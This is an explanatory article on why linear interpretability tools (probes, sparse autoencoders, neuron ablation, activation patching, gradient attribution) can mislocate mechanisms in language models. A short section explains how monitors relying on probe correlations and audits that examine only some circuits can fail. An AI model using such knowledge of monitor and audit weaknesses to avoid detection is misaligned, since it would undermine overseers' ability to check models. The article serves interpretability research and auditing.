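# Limits of linear interpretability tools for locating mechanisms in neural networks

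## What it means to locate a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers on which the output depends, and nobody decides what each weight is for. Researchers therefore have to search the trained network for the parts that produce a given behaviour. They often use three fairly simple tools: linear probes, sparse autoencoders and short lists of individual neurons. Any of these can pick out a part of the network, but it is hard to tell whether that part produces the behaviour or only carries information related to it.

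### One prediction, part by part

A language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given "Diagnostic services play an", Meta's Llama-3.1-8B assigns a probability of 0.75 to "essential" as the next word. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, switched off six of the model's neurons and ran the prompt again. The top prediction became "crucial", at 0.33, which breaks the English rule that *an* goes before a vowel sound.

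Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. The stream passes through 32 layers, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two blocks. In the attention block, several attention heads work side by side: each head computes how much weight to give the current and earlier positions, and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current stream. Only through the heads can "Diagnostic services" affect what comes after "an". The other block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles every position separately. Writing *h* for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

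*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

The MLP block in each layer of this model consists of 14,336 neurons. In the standard design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, using its own fixed input weights, and puts it through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation *n*. (Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, one of them passed through the nonlinear function, which changes little here.) The neuron then scales its fixed output vector *w* by *n* and adds the result to the stream, so the whole block contributes *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …, with one term per neuron.

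After the last layer, a matrix converts the final stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the logits into probabilities. Because all the parts contribute by addition, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logit of "essential" as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the starting vector. Rescaling steps between the blocks complicate this a little, but a larger complication is that the sum covers only direct contributions. The six neurons in the *an* example lie in layers 2 to 14, with more than half of the layers after them, and what these neurons add to the stream can change what later heads and neurons compute.

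### Four claims about a part

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" for a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains some phenomenon, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this definition to neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a mechanism in a network as the organisation of activations, representational units and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually draw a proposed mechanism as a circuit, a graph of components and the connections between them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cautions against calling whatever a method finds a mechanism. By any of these standards, a list of six neurons is not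 enough without an account of what the neurons do together.

Much of the confusion comes from the small word "in". A researcher who writes that the *an* rule is "in" those six neurons could mean any of these:

- Information about the article is present in the neurons, so that an observer could read it off their activations.
- The neurons influence the output, so that changing them changes the prediction.
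- The neurons are enough for the behaviour, which survives when the other parts in some stated scope are off.
- They are the only neurons that are enough.

Presence is the easiest to show. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from the activations at one layer, then refusal is decodable there. But that layer may not compute the refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the outcome. The *an* case is a simpler example. The vector for "an" enters the stream at the start and later layers add to it, so the article should be readable from the stream at many layers, including some that contribute nothing to the choice of the next word.

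To show that a part influences the output, researchers have to intervene, by ablating the part (switching it off) or patching it (copying in its activation from another run). Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in the article *an* and ablated the six neurons on each. The median KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was 4.99, where zero means the two are identical. The probability of the model's original first choice changed by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57. Ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

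That is good evidence of influence, but a component can also influence an answer without carrying the information that distinguishes it from other answers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose removal cut its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from *other* capital questions made almost no difference. The activations hardly varied from question to question. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular city.

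To test whether the six neurons are enough, Shilov and colleagues kept them, plus four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers being tested. The median divergence was 0.053, so the prediction mostly survived. To check that the prediction depends on these layers at all, they also ablated the six neurons, and the median rose to 3.15. Without this check, the result could have been trivial, because any handful of neurons is enough in layers that the prediction does not need. The 26 other layers and all the attention heads kept running throughout, so the experiment supports sufficiency only within the MLP blocks of six layers, not in the whole network.

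Researchers call a set of parts necessary if ablating it changes the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives the ablation of everything else in the stated scope. A set can pass both tests without being unique. Yavuz studied two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate step is "Simba" and whose answer is "Scar", and patched groups of 12 neurons in three small models to make them prefer the intermediate answer. This worked for 28 pairs of question and model. In 17 of those pairs, two subsets of the group with no neurons in common could each produce the switch alone. Finding one of those subsets would be a real causal result, but it wouldn't justify calling that subset the only location of the mechanism.

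Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, typically because of verbs such as "encodes" or phrases such as "the circuit". They attribute this to the field's young vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, offers a more finely graded scale. Its six levels range from "some decoder can predict this feature better than chance" to an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Few proposed locations have evidence of that last kind.

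### The tools and what they assume

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a property, such as whether a text is in French, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers train it on labelled examples, and its weights define one direction in the space of activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call each direction a feature and try to infer its meaning from the inputs on which it is strongly active.

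To select neurons, researchers score the network's existing neurons, often by their estimated effect on the output, and keep the *k* with the highest scores. This introduces no new directions. The selection may stay fixed for a whole task or change with every input.

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a researcher using a probe starts with a role and looks for a part that fills it, whereas an SAE supplies parts whose roles are still unknown. All three tools are linear in that each describes an activation by fixed directions or fixed coordinates, with a neuron being the special case of a direction that runs along one axis. The label "linear" fits the SAE imperfectly. Its output is a weighted sum of directions, but its encoder, which determines which features are present, applies a nonlinear cut-off after its own weighted sum.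 Picking a new top *k* for each input is also nonlinear.

Behind the use of directions stands the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation *h* on an input *x* is roughly a sum

*h*(*x*) ≈ *ρ*₁(*x*)*w*₁ + *ρ*₂(*x*)*w*₂ + …,

where each *w* is a fixed direction that belongs to one concept and each *ρ*(*x*) gives the strength of that concept on the input. In its weak form the hypothesis covers some concepts, and in its strong form all of them. Barez and colleagues count the success of probes, and of experiments that change behaviour by adding a direction to the stream, as support for the weak form. Against the strong form they cite features that occupy several interacting subspaces, and algorithms that rely on nonlinear transformations. They settle on calling the hypothesis a useful approximation, which seems about right.

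Neurons are worth taking seriously as directions because the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes affect the computation. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and get the same output.

### Superposition, and why researchers turned from neurons to features

Early work on image and language networks often tried to explain neurons one at a time, but many neurons responded strongly to several things with no evident connection. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known explanation for them is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues make this precise with two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one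 other feature's direction, and a single decoder must be able to recover the value of every feature to within a stated tolerance.

A small example stores two features in one number. Suppose *f*₁ and *f*₂ are independent, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and we store only their difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. If *h* is 1, only the first feature is on, and if *h* is −1, only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, which happens with probability *p*², because *h* is then 0, just as it is when both are off. A decoder that takes the positive part of *h* as *f*₁ and the negative part as *f*₂ accounts for 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 99% if each feature is on once in a hundred inputs. Rare features can therefore share one number with little error, but the best *linear* decoder accounts for at most 50% of each feature's variance, no matter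 how rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

If language models store features in superposition, examining neurons one by one will not yield a list of features, because each neuron responds to several. Sharkey and colleagues describe how many researchers concluded from findings of polysemantic neurons, and later of polysemantic attention heads, that a network's built-in parts were the wrong units of analysis. They turned to the SAE, a second network that learns the feature directions. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, however, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. For example, if two features lie at right angles to each other but are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

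A distributed mechanism is a computation whose work many components share, with no single one accounting for it alone. This is separate from superposition, which concerns how a network stores information. It also differs from redundancy, in which several components can each do much of the same job, so losing one changes little. The six *an* neurons show some redundancy. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing several at once disrupted the prediction. Shilov and colleagues liken this pattern to voting. A researcher who ablated the neurons only one at a time might have dismissed all of them.

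How distributed a mechanism looks also depends on the units used to describe it. A single direction in the residual stream generally involves many coordinates, so the same computation can look diffuse when described in coordinates and compact when described in directions. Saying that a behaviour is "too distributed" to locate therefore means little without specifying the units over which it is distributed.

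### What a wrong location costs

The difference most directly affects people who edit models. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes a stored fact by altering one weight matrix in one layer. It picks the layer by causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores activations one place at a time to see which brings the answer back. Causal tracing is not very stable. In a demonstration in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

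Even a sound trace may be a poor guide to where to edit a model. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that tracing scores do not necessarily predict which layer gives the most successful edit, and *Where Identity Lives* (2026) accordingly distinguishes causal involvement in a behaviour from editable storage. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models, LLaDA and Dream. In both, three methods gave closely matching locations for where the model recalls a fact. Across layers, the correlation between traced location and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well over a much broader range of layers.

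Editing the wrong component can leave the fact in the model. According to *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), methods that trace components by their effect on the output tend to select those that extract a fact for the answer rather than those that look it up, which makes the edits less robust. Joshi and colleagues note a related failure, in which an edited model gives its old answer again when the question is reworded.

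Monitoring depends less on knowing where a mechanism is. A monitor checks for signs of trouble, such as malicious intent, while a model runs, so it can use a signal that correlates with the trouble as long as the correlation holds. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a monitor that succeeded even though seven patching tests failed to localise the mechanism behind the behaviour. However, probes can fail when inputs differ from the training data, and someone who knows only that a signal used to accompany the behaviour has little basis for predicting when that correlation will fail.

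Mistakenly claiming that a mechanism is unique is riskiest for auditors. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot show that it lacks one, which is a large part of why auditors want to examine a model's internals. Barez and colleagues warn that auditing only some circuits can create false confidence when the dangerous behaviour depends on parts that nobody examined. An auditor makes this mistake by disabling one set of neurons sufficient for the behaviour and certifying the model when a second set can still produce it.

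## Testing a proposed location

### What to put in place of an activation

To switch off a neuron, a researcher replaces its activation with another number, and the result can depend on which number. *Zero ablation* uses zero, which removes the neuron's term from the sum that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. This treats zero as "absent", but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose a neuron outputs about 3 on nearly every input. The later layers were trained with that 3 present, so zeroing the neuron removes a constant they depend on, along with any information in the neuron's small variations. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score answers, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the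 network in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. If the output then gets much worse, the cause may be that unusual state rather than the loss of a function the neuron performed.

*Mean ablation* replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. This removes only the activation's variation and keeps its constant part, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled. But the average can also be a value the activation never takes. For example, a unit that outputs only −1 or +1, equally often, has a mean of 0. The average also preserves any information common to all the prompts in the dataset, and in a fly-vision study discussed later, mean replacement leaked information.

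*Counterfactual ablation*, also called resample ablation, replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. The network does produce each of these values, although it may not normally produce them in combination with the other activations present. This method removes only what differs between the two inputs. Removing Yavuz's 12 capital-city neurons mattered, but swapping their activations between questions did not, because those activations hardly varied.

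The choice of replacement activations sometimes has little effect on the result of an ablation test. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) picked the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important for each of 46 tasks in language, formal, physical and social reasoning. They replaced those neurons' activations with values from altered versions of the problems. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from different domains. Replacing the activations with their mean or with zero gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of one replacement value.

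*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the risk more generally. It calls an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that natural inputs of the intended kind produce. Divergence is harmless when it lies in directions that don't affect later computation. It is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss.

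### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the difference between the two prompts affects the answer.

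A patching map shows only the parts of the network that handle the difference between the two prompts. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" into its English equivalent would find the parts that handle the language of the prompt. Patching between two prompts about the Colosseum, one asking for its city and the other for its country, would find the parts that select which attribute to recall. The map misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if that component is essential.

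The result also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Causal tracing, the method behind ROME's choice of layer, adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while the peak with swapped subjects was hardly noticeable. Across several settings, swapping gave peaks two to five times lower. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing by pushing it off distribution, but they call their evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak.

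Patching can go in two directions. *Noising* copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to see what breaks the behaviour, and *denoising* copies them from the clean run into the corrupted one to see what restores it. Suppose component C is active only if both A and B are. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them restores nothing, since the other is still corrupted. If C instead needs just one of A and B, denoising either restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss most of a circuit.

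Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, but a component can pass the denoising test without being able to produce the answer alone. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer because its saved activation from the clean run already reflects the head's copying. Noising the head shows that it was necessary too. Joshi and colleagues likewise recommend running both tests, since a successful patch alone shows only that changing a component shifts the output.

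Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, here the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris", because components contribute to it roughly additively. A patch that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead, since a patch that damages the model indiscriminately also lowers its confidence in the wrong answer. Some components also work against the right answer, so a proposed circuit that omits all of these and half of the helpful components can look complete. A measure that penalises any departure from the clean prediction avoids this problem but also picks up irrelevant changes.

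### Necessity and sufficiency as numbers

The usual measure of this kind is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the clean prediction and *q* the prediction after an intervention, then

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) ln[*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)],

where the sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary. It is never negative, and tokens that the model thought likely count for most. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an ablation makes them 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183, which is about 0.19 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a model that was certain of one token, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that token's new probability. The median of 4.99 that followed the removal of the six *an* neurons is thus as large as a fall from certainty to 0.7%.

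Shilov and colleagues define three tests with this measure. Let *C* be the proposed group of neurons and *S* a set of layers, and count only the members of *C* that lie in *S*. Then

- necessity = *D*(*p* ‖ prediction with *C* ablated),
- sufficiency = *D*(*p* ‖ prediction with every MLP neuron in *S* ablated except *C*),
- layer necessity = *D*(*p* ‖ prediction with every MLP neuron in *S* ablated).

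A group passes on a prompt if the necessity and layer necessity scores are at least 0.7 and the sufficiency score, where lower is better, is at most 0.2. The layer necessity threshold rules out trivial cases where the prediction never needed the MLP neurons in *S*. All the ablations set activations to zero, and the last two tests leave intact a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

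The thresholds are conventions and are not especially strict. A change in probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to an even split has a divergence of 0.19 and would count as preserving the prediction. Reducing a prediction's probability from 1 to 0.5 has a divergence of 0.69 and would just miss counting as a disruption. The raw divergences are therefore worth reading alongside the pass rate. For the *an* neurons, the median sufficiency score was 0.053, well below the limit.

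### Why the scope has to be stated

The set *S* is part of the claim, because "sufficient" means sufficient with everything outside *S* still running. Widening *S* can change which parts a circuit seems to contain. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studies a six-layer protein model that predicts hidden amino acids. Nearly all proteins start with methionine, and the model usually predicted methionine when the first amino acid was hidden. The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction, and at first ablated components only at the hidden position. The core of the resulting circuit was two attention heads, one in the first layer and one in the last.

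Ablating components at *every* position changed the smallest set. The most common one now included the MLP blocks in layers 1, 2 and 4 as well as the attention block in layer 6. The last-layer head reads from a marker at the start of each sequence, and the early MLP blocks build the representation at that marker. The first experiment left these blocks running at the marker's position, so they seemed dispensable. Within the second circuit, keeping the MLP blocks on at both the marker and the hidden position preserved the prediction in every test sequence, while keeping them on at only one preserved it in none.

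Shilov and colleagues ablate neurons only at the last position of a prompt, which limits their experiments in a similar way. They note that in "2+5=", some neurons may read the numbers at earlier positions before others add them at the end, and their method would not connect the two groups.

### Controls and fresh inputs

Almost any ablation does some damage, and ablating more neurons usually does more. A necessity score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for a random set of the same size from the same layers. For learned directions, the equivalent is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an example from small models trained on sequences of brackets, where a probe could read a distance from the activations. Removing the probe's subspace of 2, 4 or 8 dimensions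 hardly affected accuracy, but removing random subspaces of the same size caused substantial drops. Without the random comparison, one might have thought the model used the distance but spread it over more dimensions than the probe had found.

Beating a random set of neurons is only a minimum requirement, because most neurons matter little on any given prompt and almost any selection of active neurons will do it. Shilov and colleagues also used a harder control, in which they shuffled neurons between their discovered groups within each layer, preserving the size of each group, its layers, and how often each neuron appeared in the collection. Among the first 10,000 groups, the real ones passed all three tests on 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones on 2.91%. The gap is large, but with thousands of groups to try, some will pass without being a coherent unit. Han and colleagues' comparison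 across domains is demanding for a different reason. The neurons for physical reasoning clearly matter, so it is informative that ablating them does much less harm to other kinds of task.

A search through thousands of candidates will find some that just happen to fit the prompts it used, so candidates must be tested on held-out inputs. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts to find their groups and roughly another ten million to test them.

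Testing a circuit on new prompts from the same source can still miss how it behaves on other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the distribution tested, and they recommend varying the prompts widely when confirming a circuit. In the protein model, the isolated circuit predicted methionine at the first position even more strongly than the full model did. It also predicted methionine in 41% of cases at later positions, where the full model never did. A test of first positions alone would have missed that the rest of the network normally outweighs this circuit at later ones.

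### Estimating effects from gradients

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and ablating them one by one would take that many runs for every prompt. Attribution replaces these runs with an estimate. Let *M* be some score of the output, such as the log probability of the top token, and suppose an intervention changes a component's activation from *a* to *a* + *δ*. The true effect and its estimate are

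Δ = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) and Δ̂ = ∇*M*(*a*) · *δ*,

where the gradient ∇*M*(*a*) measures how fast the score changes as the activation moves away from its present value. A single backward pass through the network, the calculation that training also uses, gives the gradients for all components at once. For zero ablation *δ* is −*a*, so the estimated size of the effect is the activation times the gradient, ignoring the sign. Shilov and colleagues rank neurons by this score. For a patch, *δ* is the difference between the activations in two runs, and researchers call the method *attribution patching*.

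The estimate can work well for shortlisting neurons. Earlier research had identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition, and 17 of them were among Shilov and colleagues' 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of 15 known neurons.

But the formula assumes that the score changes linearly, and networks are nonlinear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that amounts to the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). Reducing *x* from 1 to 0 lowers *f* by 0.993, but the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034, so the attribution is about thirty times too small. *AtP* (2024) reports that this problem, called saturation, affects components that determine where an attention head attends. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, small changes make no difference, although a large one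 might move the weight to another position. *AtP* proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps after that.

Curvature can also make attributions too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates with real patches and found a fairly weak correlation, with an *R*² of 0.27, and estimates about twice the true effects. One fix is to average the gradient over several points between the old activation and the new one, though the estimate then depends on the path between them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a curvature correction that accounts for most of the error and takes one more gradient-like calculation.

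None of this helps when components are redundant. Attribution estimates the effect of changing one component while the others stay as they are, so if either of two components can perform a function alone, both may get scores near zero. Attribution is best used to choose which components to ablate. Han and colleagues used it this way and checked the highest-ranked neurons with real interventions.

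### When a successful patch uses a dormant pathway

So far the patches have replaced a component's whole activation. A researcher who thinks that a *direction* holds the relevant information can patch only that. Let *v* be a vector of length one, and let *p*_A and *p*_B be the projections onto *v* of the activations *h*_A and *h*_B from two runs. Patching from A into B changes *h*_B to

*h*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*,

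and leaves everything at right angles to *v* alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect even if the network doesn't use the direction.

The smallest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. On input *x*, the hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but dormant, since it is 0 on every input.

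Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to succeed completely, even though the third unit still holds a 1. Along this direction, the runs differed only in the disconnected first unit, and the patch turned that difference into activity in the dormant second unit.

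In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found heads in layers 7 and 8 that write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and later heads that read it. It had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP block, which lies between these two groups of heads.

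They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has the desired effect on the output. They ran it once on the MLP activations in layer 8 and once on the residual stream after that layer. Below, a drop of 100% means the patch eliminated the model's average preference for the right name, and a larger drop means the patch reversed that preference.

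| Patched part | Drop in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, part unread by the main later heads removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

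Patching the MLP direction has a sizeable effect, although patching the entire MLP activation does not, and most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. Makelov and colleagues tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so simple overfitting does not explain the effects. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is probably their best evidence, since random weights contain no learned mechanism.

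The argument also bears on why ROME can edit a fact in layers where tracing doesn't place it. Makelov and colleagues showed that, over a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost entirely stopped working. An edit can therefore create a new route to an answer in a layer that didn't store the fact.

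### The reply, and what remains of the objection

Members of the Stanford group that developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" for Makelov et al.'s findings, which they see as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They think a sound direction will often have a part that is disconnected from the output.

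The reply to Makelov and colleagues applies the test of removing the disconnected part to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. Patching that unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but patching only its connected part gives 1.8, so a good direction seems to fail. The 1.8 comes from using the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a vector of length one, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives 5. (The prediction in a footnote to the reply, that rescaling would widen the gap, is therefore wrong.) The illusory direction's connected part also gives 5 after rescaling, because the toy network has one output and only one line through its hidden space affects it. Both connected parts lie along that line, so the test can't separate good directions from bad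 in this network. GPT-2's MLP blocks write to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish some directions there.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments because the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they read as a failure to find anything. They note that a 50% drop in logit difference could, in principle, mean a shift in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference here was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop reduces those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects this size would together change the answer.

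Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction could encode only "return the other answer", and would probably not work for any other fact.

The Wu and Makelov groups hardly disagree about where GPT-2 stores the name's position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their directions reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP holds hardly any of this information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the true mechanism has no settled definition, and they point out that rotating the toy network's hidden space makes the illusory direction the faithful one. Their argument depends on treating MLP blocks and attention heads as real boundaries, and on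 considering it unlikely that many layers contain strong signals that happen to cancel.

Even if patching a direction changes the output, this doesn't establish that the network uses that direction in normal operation, particularly if an optimiser chose it for its effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with patches of the whole activation at the same place, and notes that in Makelov and colleagues' results even the validated direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Patching the right direction can therefore still overestimate how much the network relies on it. Checking that the patch is not unusually large doesn't help, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations.

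Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position, and supporting the result with other evidence. Some later researchers have followed this advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for example, patches in the residual stream and chooses subspaces by how independent they are of one another, not by their effect on the output. There is still no general test for telling a natural pathway from a dormant one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

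Patching selected neurons has the same problem, because a set of neurons is also a subspace. If two neurons normally cancel each other out, patching only one changes the output even though patching both would not. Patching the whole block as well would at least reveal the discrepancy.

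## What a linear probe shows about where a computation happens

Researchers often train linear probes to find a direction to patch. Probes take little compute to train, so researchers also train them at every layer to decide where in a network to look. Both uses assume that a property is easiest to predict where the network computes or relies on it. Experiments since 2019 have tested parts of that assumption, and it fails fairly often.

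### Training a probe

Researchers start with labelled inputs, for example sentences in which every word has its part of speech. They run the network on these inputs without changing its weights and save the activations at one layer. Then they fit a linear function from activations to labels. For a property with several classes, the probe gives each class a score,

*s* = *Ah* + *b*,

where *h* is the activation, and the matrix *A* and the vector *b* are the only numbers that training adjusts. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For a numerical property, the same formula gives the predicted number directly. Finally, the researchers test the probe on held-out inputs. They report accuracy for classes and *R*² for numbers. *R*² is the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

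*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) applies this method to Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, without a picture of the board. At each of the model's eight layers, a separate probe maps an activation's 512 numbers to 192 scores, three for each of the 64 squares. The probes in the deeper layers were almost always right on held-out data.

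### What a rising curve means

Probe accuracy often climbs from layer to layer, but the layer with the steepest rise isn't necessarily where the network computes the property. Every layer works only with what earlier layers pass on, so it can't add information about the input, but it can change the form of that information.

In Othello-GPT, whether linear probes could recover the board depended on the choice of labels. When earlier researchers labeled each square black, white or empty, nonlinear probes recovered the board but linear ones did not. Linear probes worked once the labels were "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is theirs and White is to move. Ownership and turn together determine the disc's color, but no weighted sum of the two gives it. A nonlinear probe can compute the color from them,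 so its success doesn't show which version the network represents.

When a linear probe's accuracy rises at a layer, the network has by then encoded the property in a form that a weighted sum of activations can recover. Later layers may use the property in this form, or the form may be a by-product of some other computation. The rise also doesn't identify which component produced it. High accuracy doesn't always require many layers of computation, since linear probes succeeded even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

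Later layers can ignore information that a linear probe can read from an earlier one. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) includes a lemma on this point for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. According to the lemma, linear separation of two kinds of input at some layer is necessary, but not sufficient, for the network to represent them as distinct features. It is not sufficient because the next layer's weights could all be zero, which would erase the difference. The claim that it is necessary is less convincing, because the proof assumes that some single neuron is active for one kind of input and never for the other, but a network could tell the two apart by combinations of neurons.

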